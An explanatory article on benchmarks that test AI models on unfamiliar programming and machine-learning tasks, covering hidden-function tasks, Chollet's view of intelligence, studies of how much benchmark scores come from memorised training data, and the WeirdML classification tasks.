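# Testing AI on unfamiliar machine-learning tasks: hidden functions, recombined parts and constrained reimplementation

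## What is a novel-task benchmark, and how does it differ from an ordinary coding test?

A novel-task benchmark measures whether an AI system can solve problems it has not met before. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so that researchers can compare systems. A task is *novel* when its solution, and preferably its method, is unlikely to have been in the system's training data. Many of these benchmarks concern programming and machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples.

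The systems under test are mostly language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of text. Much of that text is source code and explanations of it, so the models can also write programs. A language model that can run code, read the results and try again is an *agent*, and the software that provides its tools, memory and budget is its *harness*.

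People outside the company that built a model rarely know exactly what was in its training data, so when it answers a question correctly, they often can't tell whether it worked out the answer or had seen something very similar in training. Designers already use *held-out tests*, scoring tests that the solver never sees, so that a system can't tailor its answer to them. But these tests don't stop a model from recalling an answer it saw in training. Novel tasks are meant to address this problem.

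### Two ordinary coding tests

HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is the classic small coding test. It has 164 short Python problems. For each one, the model gets a function's name and inputs and a short description of what it should do, often with sample inputs and outputs, and writes the rest. In an easy problem, the model writes a one-line function that adds one to every number in a list. In a harder one, it sees a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, and has to write the function that unscrambles it. The researchers then run the code against unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, which check that particular inputs give the right outputs. They don't compare the code's text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job.

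A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so Chen and colleagues report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. For each problem they generate *n* attempts, count the *c* that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio on the right is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, all fail. For *k* = 1, the formula simplifies to *c*/*n*. In 2021, their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 70.2% when given a hundred. By the time the GPT-4-based system in *L2MAC* (2023) reached 90.2% in one attempt, HumanEval was close to *saturation*, the point at which top systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them.

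*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on whole projects instead of single functions. The researchers collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. They selected accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests before and after each change. They kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, of which the human fix edited about 33. To succeed, the model has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Claude 2, the best-performing model in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

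Some of the tasks in SWE-bench were faulty, and in 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists three reasons for the release: overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions and awkward setup requirements.

HumanEval and SWE-bench differ greatly in scale, but the solver gets much the same help in both. Each task comes with a description of what the program should do, and tests determine whether the answer is right. The model has seen a great deal of code in the language and can use its standard libraries. Codex had trained on code from 54 million public repositories, some of which contained solutions to published exercises, so Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to make it harder for the model to recall answers. They noted that this did not guarantee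 novelty, and it could hardly do so for a task as simple as adding one to each number in a list.

### What the novel designs take away

A *hidden function*, or black box, is a function that the solver can run on inputs of its choice but cannot read. The designer has removed the specification, so the solver must infer what the function does from its outputs. A *query* is one input together with its output. Wu, Zhang and Zhang built a benchmark called BBQ-Bench from 20 such functions. In one of them, the solver sends pairs of whole numbers and must discover that the function adds their greatest common divisor to their least common multiple. Suppose it sends 5 and 7 and gets 36, which fits the rule "multiply them and add one". It then sends 4 and 6 and gets 14, but that rule gives 25, so the rule is wrong. The hard part is working out what the function does, since any competent programmer could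 write it in a line or two from a description. The solver's success depends heavily on its *hypothesis class*, the set of functions that it considers possible before it has seen any output.

A composition task keeps the specification but removes the ready-made procedure. The designer chains together *primitives*, basic operations such as sorting a list or multiplying two numbers, so that the output of one is the input of the next. For example, a task might be to sort a list of numbers, replace each with its difference from the one before, reverse the result, and multiply each entry by its position. Textbooks cover every step, but probably not the whole sequence. Chen and colleagues noticed in 2021 that Codex had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations, even when each operation was simple.

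*Constrained reimplementation* means rebuilding something with a known solution while the usual operations, libraries, language or source code are unavailable. For example, the solver might have to train a small neural network without importing any library. It may know how neural networks learn, but it can't use the ten lines of code that nearly everyone writes to train one.

With an unfamiliar dataset, the solver still has its tools and a clear goal, but the standard recipe doesn't fit. In *WeirdML*, a benchmark in which language models write code to train other models, each example in one task is a set of 512 points on a plane. Some of the points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The program has to learn to name the shape from 1,000 labelled examples. A stock image classifier takes a grid of pixels as input, which these points are not. A stock classifier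 for tables is designed for data where each column always holds the same kind of quantity, but the order of these points has no meaning. A *memorised tutorial*, a standard worked solution that a model has seen many times and can reproduce with small changes, will run on such data but may learn very little from it.

| Type of task | Written description of the goal? | Known procedure to follow? | Usual tools? | What decides the score |
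|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function (HumanEval) | Yes, often with examples | Usually | Yes | Unit tests |
| Fix a reported bug (SWE-bench) | Yes, sometimes a vague one | Often | Yes, plus the project's own code | The project's tests, old and new |
| Identify a hidden function | No, only the answers to queries | Often, once the solver has guessed the function | Yes | Correct outputs on test inputs |
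| Carry out a new composition | Yes | For each step, not for the whole | Yes | Correct outputs on fresh inputs |
| Constrained reimplementation | Yes, or a working copy to run | Yes, but it relies on what the rules forbid | No | Matching behaviour, with the constraint intact |
| Learn from an unfamiliar dataset | Yes | Only one that fits badly | Yes | Accuracy on held-out data |

Designers can also remove two things at once, for example by having an agent rebuild a program that it can run but not read.

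### Four senses of "new"

A hidden function can be a familiar one. One of the functions in BBQ-Bench returns 1 if a number is prime and 0 otherwise, which is probably one of the most common programming exercises. So it isn't obvious what makes these tasks "new", and people use the word in at least four senses.

A *new instance* is a fresh case of a familiar kind. Jimenez and colleagues point out that they can keep adding issues reported after a model's training ended, which ensures that the training data did not include the fix, though it may still have included the same sort of bug thousands of times. One of the *WeirdML* tasks is also close to a new instance. The solver must classify handwritten digits from 26 labelled examples and almost 16,000 unlabelled ones. The dataset is new, but its author concedes that a fairly standard recipe applies.

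A *new combination* arranges familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, which can be much harder than a new instance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a case from July 2026, in which Guanghan Ning tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. The model stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although he cannot tell from his games what data Anthropic used. The sample is small, but a single average over both games would have hidden the difference.

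A task calls for a *new method* when the procedures the solver knows either fail or are against the rules, so it has to devise another. This is what people usually mean by originality. It is also the hardest kind of novelty to certify, because a designer would have to know every method in the training data to be sure that none of them works.

A *new domain* is one whose objects or rules are unfamiliar, such as an invented programming language or a game without instructions. Old methods may still work very well there. For example, a solver can find the number above which an unknown function switches from 0 to 1 by repeatedly halving the range, a method taught in introductory courses.

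All four depend on a particular model and its training data, which the designer normally cannot inspect, so the designer can only say that a task is probably new. Keeping tasks secret raises that probability. *WeirdML* describes six tasks in public and gives only the names of the rest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a well-known series of reasoning tests, gives top scores only for task sets that are wholly or partly private. But secrecy guarantees only that the specific task is new. Once the format is public, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar tasks.

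### Chollet's argument about intelligence

That series of tests, ARC-AGI, grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet that makes the best-known argument for testing on unfamiliar tasks. Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does at a given task such as chess, from intelligence, which is what lets it acquire skills. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. As ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, summarises his point, developers can produce skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data.

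Suppose three people get the same mark in a Portuguese exam. One started from nothing a month ago, another started a month ago but grew up speaking Spanish, and the third has studied for ten years. They are equally skilled at Portuguese, but nobody would say they are equally quick at languages. To compare their ability to learn languages fairly, an examiner has to account for what each already knew (*priors*) and how much each has practised (*experience*).

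Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. *Generalisation* is success on cases that differ from those in training, and its difficulty reflects how far the test situations depart from anything the system has practised. He makes these quantities precise with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Without the weights that he attaches to different tasks and training histories, the measure is an average over tasks of

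$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The same skill counts for more if the system got there from less.

Whether efficiency in acquiring skills should be called intelligence is debatable. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but grants that efficiency is one manifestation of it. This weaker claim is enough for benchmark designers. Their main difficulty is measuring the experience against which efficiency is calculated. A language model's experience includes a large part of the public internet, and nobody knows how much of it is relevant to a given task. Designers can't subtract it, so they look for tasks on which it should help very little, and count the new experience the system needs during the test.

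ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, does this with small games that come without rules or a stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level is scored by dividing the number of actions a human took by the number the system took, then squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 therefore earns 1%. The article also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that people had built by hand, scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on one they didn't, so most of the relevant intelligence presumably came from the people.

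Models have since become far better at these games. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves. In the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The foundation does not call this general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The action count also covers only experience inside the game and leaves out earlier training on similar games, which belongs in Chollet's denominator too.

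### Why people who monitor AI research want such tests

AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. Unfamiliar tasks are useful to people trying to judge how far this can go, because research problems have no published solutions. An agent that reproduces known training recipes flawlessly would save engineers a lot of time, but it might not know what to do when an experiment gives a result that no tutorial covers. Ordinary coding scores don't distinguish well between these two abilities. Wu and colleagues say they built BBQ-Bench to monitor research ability. Its tasks reduce research to a short loop in which the agent chooses an experiment, looks at the result and revises its hypothesis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid for access to the models that *WeirdML* tests.

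AI has solved problems that nobody had solved before, including the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize team takes such results to mean that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. A famous conjecture is already stated exactly, and a computer can check a finished proof. But a researcher who wants to know why a model has stopped improving halfway through training has no exact statement to start from, and often no clear way to test whether an explanation is right. Hidden functions and odd datasets recreate a little of that situation in small tasks that are easy to mark.

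It is uncertain how much of actual research these benchmarks recreate. Wu and colleagues warn that their benchmark may correlate only weakly with actual research because it lacks real research questions, complex experiments and factors outside the solver's control. They add that scientists' hypotheses are messier than rules about numbers and strings.

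## How much of a coding or machine-learning score can come from memory?

How much of a score comes from memory varies widely. In November 2026, researchers reported that a model's HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4% when they gave it no credit for problems it could write out from memory. In a 2024 experiment on machine-learning competitions, disguising the tasks lowered a model's score by only 0.1 percentage points. The two studies used different models and tasks, and their tests could detect different kinds of memory.

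### Four things a model may have stored

MNIST, the dataset for one of the most familiar exercises in machine learning, contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The solver writes a program that learns from 60,000 labelled pictures and then identifies the digits in the other 10,000. Many tutorials do this with a *convolutional network*, a neural network that slides small pattern detectors across the picture. When a language model writes a program that gets 99% of those 10,000 pictures right, the model may be relying on any of four things.

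A model may have memorised the exact answers. The test pictures come in a fixed order, and their labels begin 7, 2, 1, 0, 4, so a model that remembers the whole list could submit it without training anything.

A model may reproduce a memorized tutorial program with light edits, such as new variable names. These near copies often contain traces of the original. For example, many MNIST tutorials rescale the pixels using 0.1307 and 0.3081, the average and standard deviation of MNIST's own pixels. If these numbers appear in a program for a different set of pictures, the model has almost certainly copied them.

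The model may have stored the recipe for an image classifier: rescale the pixels, stack a few convolutional layers, end with ten outputs, and train until the predictions match the labels. A memorised tutorial is most useful in this form because the model can write the program afresh in whatever programming language the task requires, without needing the original text.

The model may instead have the general skill. A skilled solver knows why convolution suits images, notices when training has gone wrong, and can work out what to do when the data come in another form.

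Different changes to the task defeat different kinds of memory:

| Change to the task | Memorised test labels | Near copy of a tutorial | Standard recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the description and leave out the name MNIST | Work, if the model recognises the data | Works | Works |
| Put the test pictures in a new order | Fail | Works | Works |
| Turn every picture on its side | Work | Works | Works |
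| Use new colour pictures of varying sizes, some with two digits | Fail | Fails | Works, with some adaptation |
| Give the training pictures in pairs, labelled only with the sum of the two digits | Work | Fails | Fails |

The recipe still works when the pictures are turned because the network trains on turned pictures too. It fails on the sums because it needs a label for each picture, although a model may have learned another recipe for that puzzle from published research. Memorised labels still work after both changes, so making a task harder doesn't stop a model that already has the answers. General skill should still work after every change in the table, but some of the changes also make the task harder, and that alone may lower a skilled solver's score. This complicates many of the experiments on memory.

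### Asking a model to complete the text

*Contamination* means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in a model's training data. The most direct test for it is to show the model part of a text and see whether it can supply the rest. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tried this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with well-known tabular datasets. They showed the models several rows and asked for the next one, or hid a nearly unique value in a row, such as a name, and asked for that. A model can't deduce the next passenger in the Titanic dataset from the previous rows, so if it keeps getting the answer right, it must have seen the file.

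GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris and Wine, two small datasets that beginners often practise on. With two larger datasets, on incomes and house prices, both models had memorised the opening rows, which tutorials tend to print, but showed no sign of having memorised the rest.

Passing such a test is close to proof that a model has memorised the text, but it doesn't show how much memory added to the model's score. Bordt and colleagues point out that failing proves little, because a different prompt might have drawn the text out. Designers can still look for memorised tasks before they publish a benchmark. MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs, includes a screen for memorisation.

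A more persistent version of the test helped discredit SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes giving GPT-5 the details of each task, including the correct fix, and 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce what they had memorized. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. For example, Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's ID, wrote out a fix to the web framework Django with the correct line numbers.

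OpenAI published a few examples and no count, so this test doesn't show how much of the models' scores came from memory. A separate audit shows why memory would have helped. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests often required a detail that the description left out, such as the name of a new function. A model that remembers the real fix can pass such a test, but even a good programmer who hasn't seen the fix will probably fail.

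GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the task had not specified, along with the version of Django that introduced it. Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by only 6 percentage points in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't attribute all 31 to memory, but even half of them would have been enough to make comparisons between leading models less reliable. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. When OpenAI tested models for memorized SWE-bench Pro tasks, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

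*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a test that removes the hints. The researchers gave four *base models*, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. If a model went on to produce another question from the test set with its reference solution, they counted that question as leaked. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, even copying a misspelling of "example", while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base produced 9.1%.

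Marking every leaked question as wrong cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.66%. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. But the model might have solved some of the leaked questions even without the leak. The drop is therefore an upper limit on what the detected leaks contributed, and their real contribution could be much smaller.

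### Comparing old tasks with new ones

Researchers also compare a model's results on material from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the value of a stock index on 20 consecutive days and asked it to predict the next day's value. For the NASDAQ, its typical error was 0.07% in 2020, before the cutoff, and 1.30% in 2022, after it. Repeating the previous day's value gave a smaller error in 2022, 1.20%, so GPT-4 predicted well only for years whose prices it had already seen.

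*TML-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to agents that do machine learning. Its tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions in which people train models on a given dataset. The chosen competitions all began in late October 2025 or later, after the training cutoff of every model tested, and the agents have no internet access. The agents therefore can't reproduce winning entries from memory, but they can still use memorised methods, because a method that is many years old often works on a new table of data.

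Dates can also mislead, because old and new tasks may differ in difficulty and companies often update a model's training data. The version of GPT-4 that Bordt and colleagues used for most of their later experiments had training data up to December 2023, when some of their "new" datasets had already been public for a year or more. The researchers could call those datasets unfamiliar only because the completion tests found no trace of them.

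### Disguising or changing the task

If a model succeeds because it recognises a task, hiding the task's identity should hurt it. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested this on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent gets the description and the data, has 24 hours to train a model, and earns a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough among the human entrants. The rules forbid it to write predictions from its own knowledge. This is a sensible precaution, since in early experiments the base model of GPT-4 could continue the Titanic dataset from its first few rows.

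Winners of Kaggle competitions often explain their methods on the site, so Chan and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o had benefited from reading those explanations. They took each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, and calculated the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each successive word or piece of a word. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has seen before, but these averages did not correlate with GPT-4o's performance. The researchers then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

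These results are evidence against one kind of memory, in which the model recognises a competition from its description and recalls a winning entry. They are not decisive, because the margin of error leaves room for a drop of about two percentage points, almost a quarter of such a low score. The model can also still use the standard recipe when the description is new, as it can with MNIST. Chan and colleagues noticed that agents did well where well-known approaches worked and had trouble debugging and recovering from mistakes, which is how a model that relies on recipes would behave. They also say that their findings on GPT-4o may not hold for later models.

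Bordt and colleagues disguised their tables in stages. They showed 20 rows with the answers to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the answer for another row. With the original Titanic data, it predicted who survived with 96% accuracy. Slightly changing some digits and obscuring names and ID numbers reduced this to 82%, although those details should hardly affect the prediction. Renaming the columns and rounding the numbers then reduced it to 80%, about the same as logistic regression, a basic statistical method, which scored 79%. Such changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points across the memorised datasets but made no significant difference on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers note that without this check they might have concluded that GPT-4 often beats traditional methods.

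The final stage replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on, and put all the numbers on a common scale. Accuracy then fell on most of the unfamiliar datasets as well. On one about incomes, it fell from 77% to 57%. GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorised that dataset, but it could no longer use its general knowledge of how things like age and education relate to income, because it couldn't tell which column was which. A human analyst would have had the same trouble. Some disguises block legitimate knowledge as well as memorised answers, so the drop in accuracy overstates how much the model relied on memorised answers.

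Researchers can go further and change the rules of the task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses variants of 11 familiar tasks in which the method stays the same but the answers change. Models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where 8 + 1 makes 10, and write HumanEval programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. A model might fail because it hasn't understood the new rule, so the researchers checked with easier questions, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (20).

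GPT-4 and three other models did consistently worse on the variants, and in arithmetic some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models were better at adding in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Giving the models sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But the models still did better than chance on most of the variants, and those that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the variants too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

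It is hard to make a variant exactly as difficult as the original. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may have to recall the note in the usual key and then convert it. Most people would also make mistakes in base 9 if they were in a hurry. Wu and colleagues expect that people would manage with enough time, and admit that it is arguable whether their 2023 models had enough. EsoLang-Bench has since extended the approach by moving programming problems into obscure languages.

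Agents in 2026 still lose points when familiar tasks change, but they keep most of their scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the MaxxBench experiment, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some alterations are as small as requiring lowercase filenames, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

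The same researchers found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro seemed to reproduce rules that it had never been given. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, and hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges, which the task doesn't mention. The model could have learned these from music textbooks, which give fairly standard ranges for the four voices. But an automatic judge found hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Schaeffer and Räuker, who ran the original version of this experiment, also edited a task so that it contradicted a remembered rule, and the model wrongly went on applying the old rule from memory.

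### Comparing a model that saw the code with one that did not

Ideally, researchers would train the same model twice, once with the material in question and once without it, and attribute any difference in scores to memory. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models because the training data are secret, as Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues note in *Learned or Memorized?* (2026).

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, came close to the ideal with Olmo-3-32B, whose developers publish its training data and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. They chose 7,422 Python functions from the data used in a later stage of training. They then gave the opening line of each function, and some of the code before it, to one checkpoint from before that stage and one from after it, and had each write the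 rest of the function.

The later checkpoint reproduced 17 functions exactly, and the earlier one, which had not trained on this collection, reproduced 12. Presumably this is because there is often one obvious way to write a simple function, or because the same code had appeared earlier in training. So an exact match is weaker evidence of memory in code than in a passenger list. Meeus and colleagues counted only the functions that the later checkpoint matched and the earlier one did not. That left 8 exact matches (0.11%) and 43 close ones (0.58%). In another 290 cases (3.9%), the later checkpoint's function did much the same thing as the original but looked quite different.

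One of the training functions calculates sales commission in three Bulgarian cities, with separate rates for each level of sales. Given little more than the function's name and inputs, the later checkpoint wrote a program with the same cities and rates, while the earlier checkpoint made up rates for New York and Los Angeles. The later checkpoint must have memorised the Bulgarian rates, since they can't be guessed from the name and inputs. A check for copied text would still have passed its program as original, because the code was organised differently.

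The 3.9% is less certain than the other figures because it rests on another language model's judgement of whether two functions are equivalent, and more lenient instructions raised it to 14.0%. When the researchers ran the functions and compared the outputs, they confirmed only 21 cases (0.28%), but many functions would not run because they needed missing files or code. In a fuller version of the study, the researchers used an agent to get the functions running and included other programming languages. They found that between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions matched in behaviour but not in text.

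The fuller version also reports that Python functions the later checkpoint reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had, on average, 83 differently worded near-equivalents in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions that it copied almost word for word tended to have near-identical copies in the data. It seems that a model memorises a text by seeing it repeated, but can learn a procedure by seeing it written in many different ways. MNIST tutorials are an extreme case of one procedure written in many ways.

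These percentages don't measure how much of a benchmark score comes from memory. The functions came from a large collection of ordinary code, and a famous exercise or benchmark problem will have appeared far more often. The comparison is also imperfect, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. The later checkpoint had trained on much more than these functions, so it may have improved at programming in general.

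Comparing text would have missed 92.2% of the functions that matched in behaviour. This weakens the common reassurance that a machine-learning agent's code does not resemble public solutions. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared an agent's programs for 30 Kaggle competitions with 1,350 public solutions and found none of the 924,750 pairs suspiciously similar. In *MLE-STAR* (2025), a language model compared an agent's solutions with popular Kaggle discussions and judged all 75 pairs to be different. These checks make outright copying unlikely, but an agent can follow a recipe without copying anyone's code. The language model's verdicts are also weak evidence unless it has been shown to recognise reused ideas.

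The September 2026 paper has a better argument. An agent that had memorised a complete solution should do almost as well in a single attempt as when it can run and revise its code. This agent did not, which is good evidence that it had not memorised one, though even a familiar method usually needs some adjustment to the data. *AgentGA* (2026) sensibly suggests reading scores on public Kaggle competitions as a measure of how well a system does with the public knowledge it already has, not how well it would do from scratch. That knowledge may include other people's tricks for preparing the data.

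### When memory is part of the ability

Many users have no reason to care whether a model's answer comes from memory. For *My benchmark for large language models* (2024), Nicholas Carlini collected nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with language models. They included making a Python function faster by rewriting it in C and finding things that are hard to search for. He doesn't mind if a model gets one right because somebody else once asked exactly the same question, and writes, "I just want the right answer." Similarly, the tutorial's program is enough for somebody who only needs a working digit classifier.

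Human experts rely on recipes too. An engineer with a new set of pictures will probably start from a network that worked last time, and nobody would call that cheating. Much of an expert's value comes from having seen similar problems before. Wu and colleagues accept that task-specific methods aren't necessarily bad when the task is familiar, but they want a good system to have something else to rely on when the task is unfamiliar.

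Carlini describes his collection as a benchmark for himself and says it does not measure general capability. Some of his tests also demand more than recall, because he wanted right answers to questions nobody had asked before. He asked models to write programs in an assembly language he had just invented, and in 2024 they rarely succeeded, even at something as simple as checking whether a number is prime.

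Whether memory distorts a score depends on what people use the score to predict. A remembered answer is useful only if the same question comes up again. Carlini may well ask what others have asked, so for him memory is part of what makes a model good. But memory is a confound when a company uses SWE-bench Verified to predict how a model will handle its private code, because that code has no published fixes for the model to remember.

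A recipe is useful much more widely. The MNIST tutorial also helps with reading house numbers or sorting ten kinds of leaf, so a score that partly reflects it is a fair guide to routine machine-learning work. It is a much weaker guide to problems like the one with the sums, where the usual method doesn't work. People also expect an expert to notice when the usual method has stopped working, and an MNIST score can't show whether a model would, because the usual method always works on MNIST.

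## Can a model train a classifier when the data fit no standard recipe?

The best models now can. *WeirdML* is a benchmark of odd machine-learning tasks by Håvard Tveit Ihle, an AI researcher and former cosmologist. Most of the tasks call for a *classifier*, a program that sorts examples into categories, as the MNIST program does with digits. Ihle wanted tasks that a program could learn from very little data, but only if its author had thought about what the data were like. The best model of late 2024 averaged 51%, and on one of the six tasks no model did significantly better than chance. By the summer of 2026, the top models averaged almost 92% on a larger set of tasks with a shorter time limit.

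### How a run works

In *WeirdML time horizons*, Ihle prints the complete prompt for the easier of two tasks about shapes. He tells the model how the data are laid out, which five shapes occur, that some of the points are noise, and that each shape always has the same size, position and orientation. He also supplies a short script that loads the data and writes random guesses in the right format. With the data already described, the model only has to find a method that suits them.

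It replies with a program that uses PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. An automatic system runs the program in an isolated environment, without internet access, on one graphics processor with 12 GB of memory. The program has to train on the labelled examples and write its predictions for the test examples before time runs out. The system then returns the program's printed output and its accuracy on the test set. The model can submit up to five programs, each starting afresh, and Ihle keeps the best result. Keeping the best result slightly overstates the model's ability, because some of the differences between submissions are due to luck.

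The model can't look at the data before it submits a program. To find out how many points in a typical example are noise, it has to submit code that estimates the number and prints it, which uses one of the five submissions.

The same model can do well on a task in one run and badly in the next, so Ihle repeats each run. If $a_{t,r,i}$ is the accuracy of submission *i* in run *r* on task *t*, the score over *T* tasks with *R* runs each is

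$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\max_{1\le i\le 5} a_{t,r,i}$$

A program that crashes or writes its predictions in the wrong format gets zero.

Version 1 had six tasks, a limit of 600 seconds per program, and usually 15 runs per model on each task. Version 2 has 17 tasks, a limit of 120 seconds, and usually five runs. The details below come from the original six tasks, which are the public ones.

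### Shapes made of unordered points

In the shapes tasks, a program has to name the shape hidden among 512 points. The points come in arbitrary order, so the first might lie on the outline in one example and be noise in the next. A carelessly written program would feed their 1,024 coordinates to an ordinary network in the order given, and shuffling the points would then give the network a completely different list for the same picture. A first layer of 256 units would alone have over 262,000 adjustable numbers, more than enough to memorise the 1,000 training examples without learning anything about shapes. Ihle notes that this sort of overfitting happens very easily here.

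The program needs a calculation that gives the same answer whatever the order. One option is to pass every point through the same small network φ, add up the results, and give the total to a second network ρ:

$$f(p_1,\dots,p_{512}) = \rho\left(\sum_{i=1}^{512}\varphi(p_i)\right)$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so neither does the prediction. The solver can also lay a grid over the plane and count the points in each square. The counts form a small picture, which a standard image classifier can classify. The solver needs one good idea about how to represent the data, and then it can use the memorised tutorial again.

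In the easy version, either approach can work well because the shapes never move, so the top of the triangle, for example, always falls in the same part of the grid. The program still has to combine many points, because noise is mixed in with the outline and the outline's points are unevenly spread. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 98% on this task in version 1.

The hard version gives every shape a random position, rotation and size. A star in one corner fills different squares from a star in the middle, and 1,000 examples are too few to show every shape in every position. The program can make more by shifting, turning and resizing the examples it has (*data augmentation*), because a star is still a star after these changes. Alternatively, the program can calculate something that these changes don't affect, such as the relative distances between pairs of points. The distances stay the same when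 a shape moves or turns, and dividing them all by their average removes the effect of size.

That would work on a clean outline, but not on a noisy one. Suppose 128 of the 512 points lie on the shape. Then only about 6% of all pairs consist of two points from the shape, and the average distance mostly reflects the noise. The solver has to handle the noise and the geometry together, which is much harder than handling either alone.

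In version 1 of WeirdML, the best average on the hard version of the task was 32%, compared with 20% for guessing. But Ihle's page on version 1, *WeirdML Benchmark*, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini each had runs slightly above 60%. These models could produce a workable method, but not reliably.

### Reassembling shuffled pictures

In two other tasks, the program receives a 27-by-27-pixel picture that Ihle cut into nine square patches and shuffled. It has to put each patch back in its place.

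The easy version uses small grey pictures of clothes on a black background. The clothes are always in the middle, so a patch that shows the left edge of a shirt almost certainly belongs on the left. A program can get a decent score by placing each patch without checking whether it fits its neighbours. For the hard version, Ihle cut random sections out of larger colour photographs. A patch of grass could belong anywhere in these, so the program has to compare the patches.

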